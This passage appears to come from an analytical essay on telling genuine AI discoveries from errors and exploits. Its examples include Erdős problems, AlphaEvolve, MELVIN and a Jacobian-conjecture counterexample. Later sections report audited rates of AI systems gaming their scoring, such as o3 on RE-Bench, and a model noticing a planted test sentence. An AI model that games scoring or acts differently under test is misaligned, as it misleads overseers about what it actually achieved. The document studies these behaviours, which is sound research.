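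Weil's post is no longer online. The following month, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), which Weil coauthored, described the same work accurately, listing the solutions under "deep literature search". The proofs were correct, so checking them would not have exposed the mistake in Weil's post, and someone had to ask Bloom what "open" meant.

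OpenAI has since released new mathematics on a much larger scale, some of it with ordinary errors. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the company published 722 manuscripts in October 2026, after its model attempted about 4,000 problems. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14. A checking program that Liu helped develop found mistakes in each of 11 manuscripts it examined, although a mistake in a proof doesn't necessarily make the theorem false.

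### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices (tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on a 4 by 4 matrix split into four 2 by 2 blocks, and using it at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. The announcement called the new method the first improvement on Strassen's in 56 years for complex-valued matrices, a condition many readers missed.

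Critics soon pointed out that Shmuel Winograd had needed only 48 multiplications in 1968, and that Abraham Waksman had needed 46 in 1970. Winograd's method uses the identity

*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ = (*a*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₂ + *b*₁) − *a*₁*a*₂ − *b*₁*b*₂.

Each of the 16 entries in the answer needs two products of the first type, which makes 32. The products *a*₁*a*₂ and *b*₁*b*₂ can be reused along a row or column, so they add only 16 more.

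The identity requires *a*₂*b*₂ and *b*₂*a*₂ to be equal, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. So unlike Strassen's method, this one can't multiply large matrices by splitting them into blocks. Methods that work on blocks matter more in theory because they can be applied repeatedly to multiply matrices of any size. For *n* by *n* matrices, the number of multiplications grows roughly as *n*<sup>2.807</sup> with Strassen's method and *n*<sup>2.792</sup> with AlphaEvolve's.

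An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, had reached 47 multiplications in 2022, but only for arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Soon after AlphaEvolve's announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version of the 48-multiplication method that doesn't need complex numbers.

| Method | Multiplications | Entries it covers | Works on blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
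| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | Any numbers whose order doesn't matter in multiplication | No |
| Strassen, 1969, used twice | 49 | Any number system, including real, complex and modulo 2 | Yes |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | As Winograd's, if division by 2 is possible | No |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Numbers modulo 2 | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Complex numbers, and real ones by way of complex arithmetic | Yes |
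| Dumas and colleagues, 2025 | 48 | Any system with division by 2, including the real numbers | Yes |

Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubted the method's practical value. Some of its multiplications involve complex numbers even when both matrices are real, and each of those takes three real multiplications. The total for real matrices is therefore between 50 and 144, more than Strassen's 49. Davis also noted that theorists already have methods whose number of operations grows as *n*<sup>2.37</sup>, although these are completely impractical.

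AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices is correct, and it was new among methods that work on blocks of complex numbers. But the claim that it was the first to use fewer than 49 multiplications is false.

### Google's chip layouts

The dispute over Google's chip-design software has lasted much longer, partly because outsiders can't repeat the main experiment. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement learner could arrange the large components of a chip in under six hours, and that its layouts matched or beat those of human experts on all the key measures. Google has used the method, now called AlphaChip, in several generations of its own AI chips.

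Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues tested Google's chip-layout method on public chip designs in 2023, after rebuilding parts that Google had not released. The method generally did worse than simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and gradually becomes less likely to accept bad ones. Igor Markov, another critic, argued that the original paper had used weak comparisons and left out details needed to reproduce it. One concern was that the method had used starting positions from commercial design software.

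Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that Cheng's group had not run the same method. It had not first trained the learner on other chips, had used much less computing power, and had stopped training early. The public designs also used older chip technology. According to Google's team, the starting positions served only to group small components, and the method worked without them.

The argument about prior training is hard to settle because Google had reported, in the instructions for its public code, that training from scratch worked as well as prior training on one public design. Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that they work, but not that they beat the best alternatives. A fair comparison would test every method on the same designs with the same amount of computation, include prior training for the learning-based method, and make all the layouts public.

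### How to check whether a result is new

To check whether a result is new, researchers state it precisely in terms that a person from another field would understand, then search for the idea under other names. Bubeck and colleagues describe how GPT-5 found a solution to Erdős problem 515, which is about integrals of a certain kind of function. The solution was in a paper that covered a more general class of functions and mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem. The solution to problem 1043 was in a brief remark between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. Giving a language model the whole problem can work better than guessing which keywords an earlier researcher used.

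The search should also include sources outside the research literature, such as competition problems. Erdős problem 397 concerns the numbers *B*(*n*) = (2*n*)!/(*n*!)². It asks whether there are only finitely many ways for two products of these numbers to be equal when every *n* is different. There are infinitely many. For any whole number *a* of at least 2, let *c* = 8*a*² + 8*a* + 1. Then

*B*(*a*) × *B*(2*a* + 2) × *B*(*c*) = *B*(*a* + 1) × *B*(2*a*) × *B*(*c* + 1).

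In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems, and another AI system formalized them in Lean. But Liu reports that one of the problems, number 397, had appeared on China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Finding nothing is weaker evidence of novelty than it may seem. Suppose that half of the problems on a list have a published solution, and that a search finds 80% of those solutions. Among the problems for which it finds nothing, the share with a published solution is still

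(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%.

Bubeck and colleagues accordingly call a failed search only a "soft certificate".

The next step is to ask specialists, preferably several, because even experts miss relevant work. GPT-5 proved half of the answer to a coding theory question that Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had wondered about for years, and they worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as Alon's. When they asked GPT-5 Pro about the question in a new conversation, it named Alon's paper. Asking a model for earlier work should therefore be a separate step from asking it for a proof.

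Specialists may also know about work that no search can find. Liu reports that after OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, researchers in the field suggested that some key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

Researchers should reread the original problem and compare it with the new result and any earlier one. The paper on problem 515 solves it only if the paper's definition of a technical term allows functions to become infinite at certain points, so mathematicians had to check that definition. A new result may also answer an easier question than people assume. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof did not address the more famous problem, which has no outside force, and mathematicians also disputed whether the formal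 statement in Lean matched the intended one.

A problem can stay open for 50 years because nobody tried to solve it, so even a correct answer to the original question may be less impressive than the question's age suggests. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's warning that many of the easier Erdős problems have never received serious study.

Finally, researchers should find out when the earlier result became public. Three of the A-Lab's compounds were missing from GNoME's copy of the database of known crystals because other chemists reported them after the copy was made. They were no longer new by the time the A-Lab paper appeared. The date also affects how much credit a rediscovery deserves. If the earlier solution appeared before the model's training data was collected, the model may have reproduced it from that data instead of deriving it.

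## Genuine discoveries first taken for errors

Researchers have also doubted correct results, usually because the results broke a limit they believed in. In the published cases, researchers recognized the results as correct because someone kept investigating.

### Ten dimensions from two crystals

The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program called MELVIN to design quantum optics experiments. It randomly combined virtual laboratory parts, such as beam splitters and crystals, and calculated the quantum state of the resulting light. Whenever a combination did something useful, MELVIN added it to its set of parts.

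Krenn was looking for complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link in which measuring one photon (a particle of light) determines the result of measuring another. Krenn explained to Dharna and colleagues that a pair of photons is entangled in three dimensions if, for example, both can be red, both green or both blue. MELVIN had two crystals that could each produce one such pair. Each of the three possibilities for one pair can occur with each of the three for the other, so Krenn expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions.

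According to *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020), all but one of the solutions stayed within this limit, and the exception had ten dimensions. Krenn recalls in Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* that his first thought was "My program has a bug because the solution cannot exist".

After days of discussion with his doctoral adviser, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn found the mistake in his own reasoning. He had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In MELVIN's design, all four photons came from either the first crystal or the second, and the experiment left both possibilities open. The photons' origin therefore became another property that could be entangled.

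A simpler experiment from 1994 shows how strange this effect is. Photons from one crystal pass through a second crystal, and their paths then overlap so exactly with those of the second crystal's photons that no detector can tell which crystal a pair came from. Suppose that each crystal alone would produce 1,000 pairs per second. Two ordinary sources would produce 2,000 together. But when nothing can reveal the source, quantum mechanics adds the two waves before squaring the result to get the rate, which is

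2,000 × (1 + cos *φ*),

where *φ* measures how far the waves are out of step. The detectors register 4,000 pairs per second when the waves are in step and none when they are exactly out of step.

Leonard Mandel's group had demonstrated this kind of effect in 1991, so MELVIN's state did not depend on a fault in Krenn's simulator. MELVIN had rediscovered a technique that nobody had connected with complex entanglement. Krenn and his colleagues extended the idea by hand and published it in *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2016).

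They also counted the ways of combining one, two, three and four sources of photon pairs, and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. An online encyclopedia of number sequences lists the same numbers as the ways to divide a round-robin tournament into rounds for two, four, six and eight players. That is a problem in graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines, so physicists could then translate questions about experiments into graph theory and translate the answers back. Another group later built a four-crystal experiment on a chip, which tested an extension of the idea rather than the ten-dimensional state itself.

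### Too few rules and no feet on the ground

Babak Hodjat evolved sets of if-then rules to act as a multiplexer, a circuit that selects among signals. Lehman and colleagues report that some solutions seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters tested one on every possible input, expecting to expose a bug in the scoring, but it was right every time.

They then read the code and found that the solution used the order in which the software applied its rules. A small example shows how this saves rules. Suppose a multiplexer has a control wire *a* and two data wires, and must output the first data wire's value when *a* is 0 and the second's when *a* is 1. If the rules can run in any order, it needs four of them, one for each combination of *a* and the selected wire's value. If the software stops at the first rule that applies, three are enough:

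1. If *a* is 0 and the first wire is 1, output 1.
2. If *a* is 1 and the second wire is 1, output 1.
3. Otherwise, output 0.

A perturbation test that shuffled the rules would have rejected Hodjat's solution, even though it was correct for the software it ran on. Rejecting it would make sense only if the rules had to work in any order.

Antoine Cully and colleagues had a similar surprise with a six-legged robot. They wanted a large collection of gaits so that a damaged robot could quickly find one that still worked. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, sorted simulated gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground and looked for the fastest gait in each category. The team thought no gait could fit the category in which no foot ever touched the ground, but the algorithm found one. A video showed the robot lying on its back and walking on its elbows.

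The gait was only simulated, so anyone who wanted to use it would still have to test it on the real robot.

In another MAP-Elites experiment, researchers disabled a robot's gripper so that it couldn't open or close. They expected the arm only to push a small box around. The algorithm instead found a way to force the gripper's fingers open by hitting the box, so that they held it firmly.

### Move 37 and the detector designs

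No quick test could show whether AlphaGo's Move 37 was good. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver of DeepMind says some players suspected that the operator had made a mistake because AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go players learn to play that move only on the third or fourth line.

Checking the program's own record of its move could rule out an operator's mistake, but not a bad move. Marc Lanctot, who watched with colleagues in London, recalls that they were unsure for the next hour or two how the game would turn out. AlphaGo won, but a strong player can win despite a bad move. Better evidence came later, when Go players studied the move and concluded that it was reasonable.

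Some designs cost too much to test decisively. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a computer search to design instruments that detect tiny distortions of space with laser light. Some of the unusual designs outperformed the best human ones in simulation, but a full test would require building a detector several kilometers long. Researchers can still simulate the designs with separate software and try to explain why they work, as Krenn did with MELVIN's state.

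### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false and credited the AI model Claude Fable 5 with helping to find a counterexample. Mathematicians could check this startling result within minutes.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map is reversible nearby, so neighboring inputs give different outputs. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

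Alpöge's map turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three numbers:

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) notes that direct computation shows the determinant is always −2. Yet three inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). This output doesn't determine the input, so the map has no inverse of any kind.

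Anyone can check the outputs by hand. For the second input, 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2, so the first output number is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The determinant has to equal −2 at infinitely many points. Testing individual points can't normally prove that, but this determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 14, so if it equals −2 at every point of a 15 by 15 by 15 grid, it equals −2 everywhere. Checking those 3,375 points with exact arithmetic would therefore prove the claim, though having a computer expand the formula is quicker.

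Doubts about the result didn't last long. The writer Greg Egan (2026) posted within hours that the counterexample was easy to check and certainly correct. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that someone had already checked it in the proof checker Lean by the time he woke the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified it with another proof checker, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

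Claude itself still gave the old answer, that nobody had found a counterexample, when Cook (2026) asked it in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* what mathematicians had believed before one was found. The question didn't include the formula, so Claude had nothing to calculate. A person or language model reviewing a result can reject a discovery in the same way by relying on what is already known.

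Before seeing the map, a mathematician would have had good reason to think no such map existed. The determinant of a general map of this degree is constant only if 1,329 of the determinant's coefficients are zero, but the map has only 360 coefficients to adjust. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) cites this count from the mathematician Terence Tao, who thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to find such a map.

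The count is misleading because the conditions are related. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, Tao rebuilds the map by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which of its three factors is chosen as the linear one. Three inputs can therefore give the same output. But after a slight change to the cubic, it is still clear which factor was chosen, so the map is reversible near each split. Tao still had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why three ordinary coordinates can describe the inputs.

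Gao (2026) reports in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that other mathematicians found an infinite family of counterexamples the next day and a geometric explanation three days after that. Arno van den Essen, who had written a book on the conjecture, published *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). The conjecture remains open for maps with two variables.

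Other AI counterexamples have been less convincing. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes some, including a graph with a single point, that disproved only a loosely worded version of a conjecture. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) mentions a claimed disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture that was reportedly invalid because the AI had used an object the conjecture excludes. As with a theorem proved in Lean, someone has to check that the counterexample answers the intended question.

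The calculation also can't show how much of the work the AI did. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that finding the counterexample took more than a one-line prompt, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*.

### Why the limits were wrong

In four of these cases, the argument for the limit depended on an assumption that turned out to be false:

| Result | Why it seemed impossible | False assumption | What settled it |
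| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MELVIN's state | Two pairs allow only 3 × 3 dimensions | Each crystal produces one pair | Tracing the effect to an experiment from 1991 |
| Multiplexer | It had too few rules | The order of the rules doesn't matter | Testing every input |
| Elbow walking | No foot touched the ground | A robot must walk on its feet | Watching a video |
| Jacobian counterexample | There were far more conditions than adjustable coefficients | The conditions are unrelated | Direct calculation |

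A researcher who writes out the argument for a limit can check each step separately. Doing so would quickly distinguish Krenn's limit from the one that Feldt's aircraft brake violated. Krenn's limit depended on where the photons came from, while the limit on the brake followed from the energy of a moving aircraft.

These examples probably make decisive tests seem more common than they are. A correct result that is hard to test is more likely to remain under suspicion, so researchers are less likely to publish it.

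### Rules that end a trial too early

Researchers can also set up a search so that it rejects behavior they would suspect of being an error. Batra and colleagues (2024), for example, found the hip-sliding gait described earlier only after they removed the rule that ends a trial when the robot's torso drops too low.

Ending a trial when the robot falls saves computing time and keeps the learning algorithm from undervaluing what the robot did before the fall. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a robot that walks perfectly for ten seconds, then falls and thrashes on the ground. The algorithm judges each action by the rewards that follow, so if the trial continued, penalties for thrashing would make the earlier steps look worse than they were.

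*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) tried ending a humanoid's trial when its head came within 1.1 meters of the ground, which rules out crawling as well as falling. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animals to copy recorded movements, ends a trial when the body strays too far from the recording, to avoid training on "unrecoverable states". That rule suits copying a known movement but would be a poor choice in a search for new ways to move, since Batra's robot moved well from a position that the benchmark treats as a failure.

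Ending every trial when the robot falls can hide a discovery more completely than capping high scores. A capped result still reached a high score, which someone could look up later. But if trials end at the fall, the robot never gets enough practice to learn to move along the ground, so the records contain no sign of that gait. Researchers have to run another search without the rule to find it.

### When a doubtful result is worth checking

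Let *p* be the chance that a result is genuine, *V* the value of the discovery if it is, and *c* the cost of a decisive check. Checking the result is better than dismissing it when

*p* > *c*/*V*.

If a check takes one day and the discovery would be worth 1,000 days of work, a result with only a 0.2% chance of being genuine is worth checking. The Jacobian counterexample took minutes to check, so even someone almost certain it was wrong had good reason to do the calculation.

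A similar comparison shows when to check a result. If acting on an exploit would cause a loss *L*, checking is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*. For an aircraft brake, *L* could include a crash, so engineers should test the design even if they are nearly sure it works.

Deciding whether to investigate an odd result is harder when there is no quick way to check it, because investigating every one would leave little time for anything else. In the carbon search described earlier, the physicists were looking for a new low-energy molecule similar to a buckyball, a hollow ball of carbon atoms. They ended the collaboration after the second impossible structure. Their decision was understandable, but nobody learned whether correcting the model again would have led to a real molecule.

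*V* is also hard to estimate in advance. Kenneth Stanley was breeding pictures on the website Picbreeder when an alien face unexpectedly began to look like a car. Lehman and colleagues report that this gave him the idea for novelty search, an algorithm that rewards solutions for being different rather than for getting closer to a goal. Batra and colleagues later found the hip-sliding gait with a method based on novelty search.

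### Why wrong rejections are hard to count

Researchers eventually accepted all the surprising results in the table. Because they rarely publish or revisit results they have dismissed, we can't tell from four such cases how many genuine discoveries they have permanently rejected. They could have accepted four out of five genuine discoveries that they first doubted, or four out of 500.

Lehman and colleagues' collection can't show which is closer to the truth, because they chose 32 stories from 90 submissions, and people could submit only surprises they remembered. Reports of AI solving open problems in mathematics are selective too. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, repeat Tao's complaint that people announce successes but not failures.

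Wrongly accepted results are easier to find than wrongly rejected ones because published claims attract critics. Outsiders exposed the flaws in Sakana's GPU results within days, but nobody outside a laboratory can question a result that its researchers deleted. Wrong rejections are therefore underrepresented among published cases, by an unknown amount.

Researchers can sometimes find that a check rejects good work before they lose a discovery to it. Adamczewski and Bloom report that another benchmark of open mathematical problems dropped two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers could not detect correct solutions reliably enough. When the check is a researcher's own judgment, a laboratory could keep its rejected results and the reason for each, and ask someone else to re-examine a random sample.

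## Error rates of the checks and how surprises are finally classified

Measuring how often researchers reach the wrong verdict requires a record of every surprising result from a search, which checks it passed and what it turned out to be. Published studies usually include only part of this record. One of the fullest counts comes from mathematics, where a team ran an AI system on a long list of open problems and reported what happened to its answers.

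### The screening of 700 Erdős problems

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini to attempt 700 problems listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website. An AI check narrowed down the answers, and human experts then judged whether the remaining ones were correct and new.

*Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* reports that the Aletheia system produced candidate solutions to 212 problems, and that mathematicians could classify 200 of these as correct or incorrect. A summary of *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* adds that 63 were technically correct, but only 13 addressed the problem as intended.

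| Stage | Answers | Share of those judged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimed solutions | 212 | |
| Experts could judge them | 200 | 100% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Also addressed the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |
| Also seemed new | 5 | 2.5% |

More than two thirds of the judged answers were wrong. Another 50 were correct but did not solve the problem as intended. These resemble exploits, because a loosely worded problem can have an easy answer that its author did not foresee. Of the remaining 13, eight were already in the literature. An answer known only to have passed the AI check therefore had about a 1 in 40 chance of being a new solution.

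Even five may be too many, because Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* credits the same project with four new solutions and nine old ones. The article doesn't explain the difference, but reclassifying one solution from new to old would account for it. Such changes are common. When AI solved problem 728 in January 2026, Tao wrote that in most previous cases someone had later found a solution in the literature.

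The experts in the study judged only the answers that the AI check had passed, so nobody knows how many correct answers it rejected. If it rejected five new solutions, the project lost half of its discoveries at the first step. Grading a random sample of the rejected answers would give an estimate.

These figures describe one system in January 2026, and AI systems have improved quickly since. In May, another DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. That is 2.5%, compared with 0.7% in the earlier study if all five solutions were new. Some of the increase may come from the choice of problems, because the second team used only those that people had already written in formal logic.

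### What the public tallies count

Bloom's website listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open at the end of October 2025, according to Bubeck and colleagues. By August 2026, Quanta Magazine counted 652 open and 565 solved. The number of solved problems therefore rose by about 145, but this is not a count of new proofs, because Bloom added more than 100 problems in the meantime and also marks a problem as solved when somebody finds an old proof.

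Terence Tao keeps a public list of AI contributions to these problems. Scientific American reports that, according to this list, AI had helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved since October 2025, mostly through better literature searches. Most of these contributions were therefore rediscoveries, and the list is useful partly because it separates them from new proofs. It can't be used to estimate how often AI succeeds, because most failures go unreported. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao coauthored, likewise cautions that its cases can't be used to estimate research success across the field.

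The effect of leaving out failures is easy to see in research papers. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, examined 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March 1 and August 20, 2026. In 1,712 of them, the authors disclosed that AI had made a substantial contribution to the mathematics. These papers discussed named open problems 717 times, with these outcomes:

| Outcome, as the authors described it | Number |
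| --- | --- |
| Proved the conjecture | 329 |
| Disproved the conjecture | 181 |
| Partly solved the problem | 93 |
| Left the problem open | 103 |
| Unclear | 11 |

The first two rows make up 71% of the total, about 100 times the share of problems for which Feng and colleagues reported a new solution. The two percentages measure different things, because Feng and colleagues counted every problem they tried, while mathematicians usually write a paper only after they have found something. Jin and colleagues also used a language model to extract the outcomes from the authors' descriptions, and nobody checked the 510 claimed solutions for the study. Some claims may never be checked. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read.

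### AlphaEvolve's outcomes on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues avoided much of this bias by reporting every problem they gave AlphaEvolve, even those they tried only briefly. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on most of the 67 problems, improved on it for several, and fell short of it on others.

The researchers had looked up the best known results, so they knew the matches were rediscoveries. The matches are evidence that the search works, much as a known correct answer is useful for testing an evaluator.

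Some of the improvements were small. For example, one problem asks for the largest constant that makes a certain inequality true for every suitable function. Mathematicians knew this constant was between 1.28 and 1.50992, and AlphaEvolve found a function that lowered the upper bound to 1.5032, about 0.4% lower. An exact evaluator can confirm an improvement of any size, but counting improvements gives this one the same weight as a breakthrough.

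The outcome could also depend on what the researchers told the system. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of grid points that meet a condition about lines. In a grid with *q* points along each side, where *q* is a perfect square, mathematicians can leave out roughly *q*<sup>3/2</sup> of the *q*² points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only about *q* log *q*, which is far fewer in a large grid. When the researchers told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it eventually matched the known result. Its first failure was poor evidence of what it could do, and nobody can give such a hint for a problem whose best answer is unknown.

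Georgiev and colleagues mention that AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes but don't say in how many experiments, so readers can't tell from their results what share of its high scores came from exploits.

### Measured rates of exploits

Audits of coding and optimization runs show how often models exploit the scoring. In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, reported that OpenAI's o3 had done so in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. On a larger and more varied set of tasks, the rate was below 1%. METR suggested that exploits were more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function there.

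The next table compares METR's rates with others from studies described earlier.

| Study | System and task | Share with exploits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, June 2025 | o3, RE-Bench | About 30% of runs |
| METR, June 2025 | o3, larger set of tasks | Under 1% of runs |
| CAISI, December 2025 | o4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 1.0% of tasks |
| *SOL-ExecBench*, 2026 | GPU kernels | 14.5% of submissions |
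| Helff and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5 nano, train puzzles | 36.8% of puzzles |
| Helff and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5, train puzzles | 0.4% of puzzles |
| Oved and colleagues, 2026 | One search method, transaction scheduling | 5% of runs |

The rates range from under 1% to more than a third, and both extremes come from the same puzzles. An average would be meaningless because the rate depends on the model, whether the task has a loophole, and how easily the model can find it. Most of these figures are probably too low, since auditors can count only the exploits they recognize.

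These rates all give the share of runs that contained an exploit, but researchers judging a surprising result need to know what share of surprising results are exploits. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs use an exploit, two make a real breakthrough, and only these 12 beat the previous record. Exploits then occur in 1% of the runs but account for 83% of the new records.

Researchers could measure the base rate directly by choosing a threshold before the search, investigating every result above it and publishing all the verdicts. *KernelBench-Verified* came close when reviewers examined its suspiciously fast kernels, but only six were left to judge after the earlier checks.

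### The two anecdote collections as data

The two published collections of surprises seem to offer another way to estimate the base rate. Lehman and colleagues present 32 anecdotes under 27 headings, and Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes. The table sorts them by verdict, counting headings for the first collection because some headings combine closely related anecdotes.

| Verdict | Lehman and colleagues, headings | Dharna and colleagues, anecdotes |
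| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit | 10 | 16 |
| Genuine discovery or valid surprise | 8 | 4 |
| Rediscovery | 0 | 2 |
| Valid solution that nobody wants | 0 | 1 |
| Depends on the purpose | 1 | 1 |
| Not a scored solution | 8 | 2 |

Several of these classifications are debatable. The table counts FunSearch as a genuine discovery, although it also produced exploits, and Krenn's ten-dimensional state as a rediscovery, although it led to new physics. The last row includes Lehman and colleagues' eight stories about similarities with biology, such as the one about parasites that evolved among Tom Ray's self-copying programs. It also includes a test in which the language model Claude 3 Opus wrote that a sentence about pizza toppings seemed to have been planted to check whether it was paying attention.

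If we count only the cases in the first two rows, genuine results make up 44% of the first collection and 20% of the second. Neither figure estimates the base rate, because the editors chose which stories to include. Dharna and colleagues also organized much of their collection around the ways AI systems exploit their objectives and environments. Neither paper records how many searches produced no surprise, or how many exploits researchers fixed without reporting them.

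Selection of this kind can hide the true rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 surprises are genuine and the rest are exploits. If half of the genuine ones but 2% of the exploits end up in a collection, it will contain 25 genuine discoveries and 19 exploits. A reader would think that most surprises were genuine, when 95% were exploits.

Lehman and colleagues thought the most common source of surprise was probably a mismatch between the score and the researcher's intention. They suggested surveying researchers to find out how often surprises happen. A survey would include researchers without a good story to tell, but it would still rely on memory, so logging every surprise as it happens would be better.

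The collections are more useful for showing how a verdict can change. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, was studying simulated organisms that could release a substance that helped their neighbors but was costly to produce. When the researchers raised the cost, most populations soon stopped releasing it, but some continued, even when the experiment was repeated many times. Frénoy found that in these populations the genes for helping often overlapped with genes the organisms needed to survive, so a mutation that removed one would usually damage the other. He thought this was probably an uninteresting quirk of the software. When he presented it at a laboratory meeting, his colleagues told him that overlapping genes also exist in nature and that biologists don't fully understand how they evolve. Without that meeting, he might have dismissed a genuine finding without anyone noticing the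 mistake.

### What several checks can achieve together

Even when few surprising results are genuine, one that passes several checks can be very likely to be genuine. Suppose one surprising result in 20 is genuine, and each check passes 95% of genuine results and 20% of exploits. By Bayes' rule, each pass then multiplies the odds that a result is genuine by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75.

The table follows 2,000 surprising results, of which 100 are genuine and 1,900 are exploits. The fourth column assumes that the checks make independent mistakes. The last column assumes that the checks share a blind spot that lets 10% of exploits pass all of them, while each check alone still passes 20% of exploits.

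| Checks passed | Genuine results left | Exploits left, independent checks | Share genuine, independent checks | Share genuine, shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 1,900 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 95 | 380 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 90 | 76 | 54% | 30% |
| 3 | 86 | 15 | 85% | 31% |

With independent checks, a result that passes all three is 85% likely to be genuine. With the shared blind spot, the figure is only 31%, because the 190 exploits that can pass every check outnumber all the genuine results. Further checks of the same kind would hardly raise the figure. Looking at each check separately would not reveal the difference, because each has the same error rates in both cases.

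Together, three checks also reject 14 of the 100 genuine results, though each check alone rejects only 5% of them. Researchers can reduce this loss by weighing all the evidence instead of discarding a result after one failure. If the checks err independently, each failure multiplies the odds that a result is genuine by 0.05/0.80, or one sixteenth. A result that passes two checks and fails one is about 7% likely to be genuine, slightly more than before any checks. That may justify another look if the discovery would be valuable.

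These error rates are invented. Researchers would have to estimate a real check's error rates by testing it on known exploits and known genuine results that resemble the case they are judging. The detection rates given earlier for language-model reviewers show how much such rates can vary between tasks.

### Which check to run first

If researchers stop at the first failure, the order of the checks affects the cost but not which results survive. Suppose that check A costs *c*<sub>A</sub> and rejects a share *r*<sub>A</sub> of results, and that check B costs *c*<sub>B</sub> and rejects a share *r*<sub>B</sub>. If the two reject results independently, running A first costs on average

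*c*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *r*<sub>A</sub>)*c*<sub>B</sub>

per result, because B is needed only for those that pass A. Comparing this with the cost of the opposite order shows that A should come first when

*c*<sub>A</sub>/*r*<sub>A</sub> < *c*<sub>B</sub>/*r*<sub>B</sub>.

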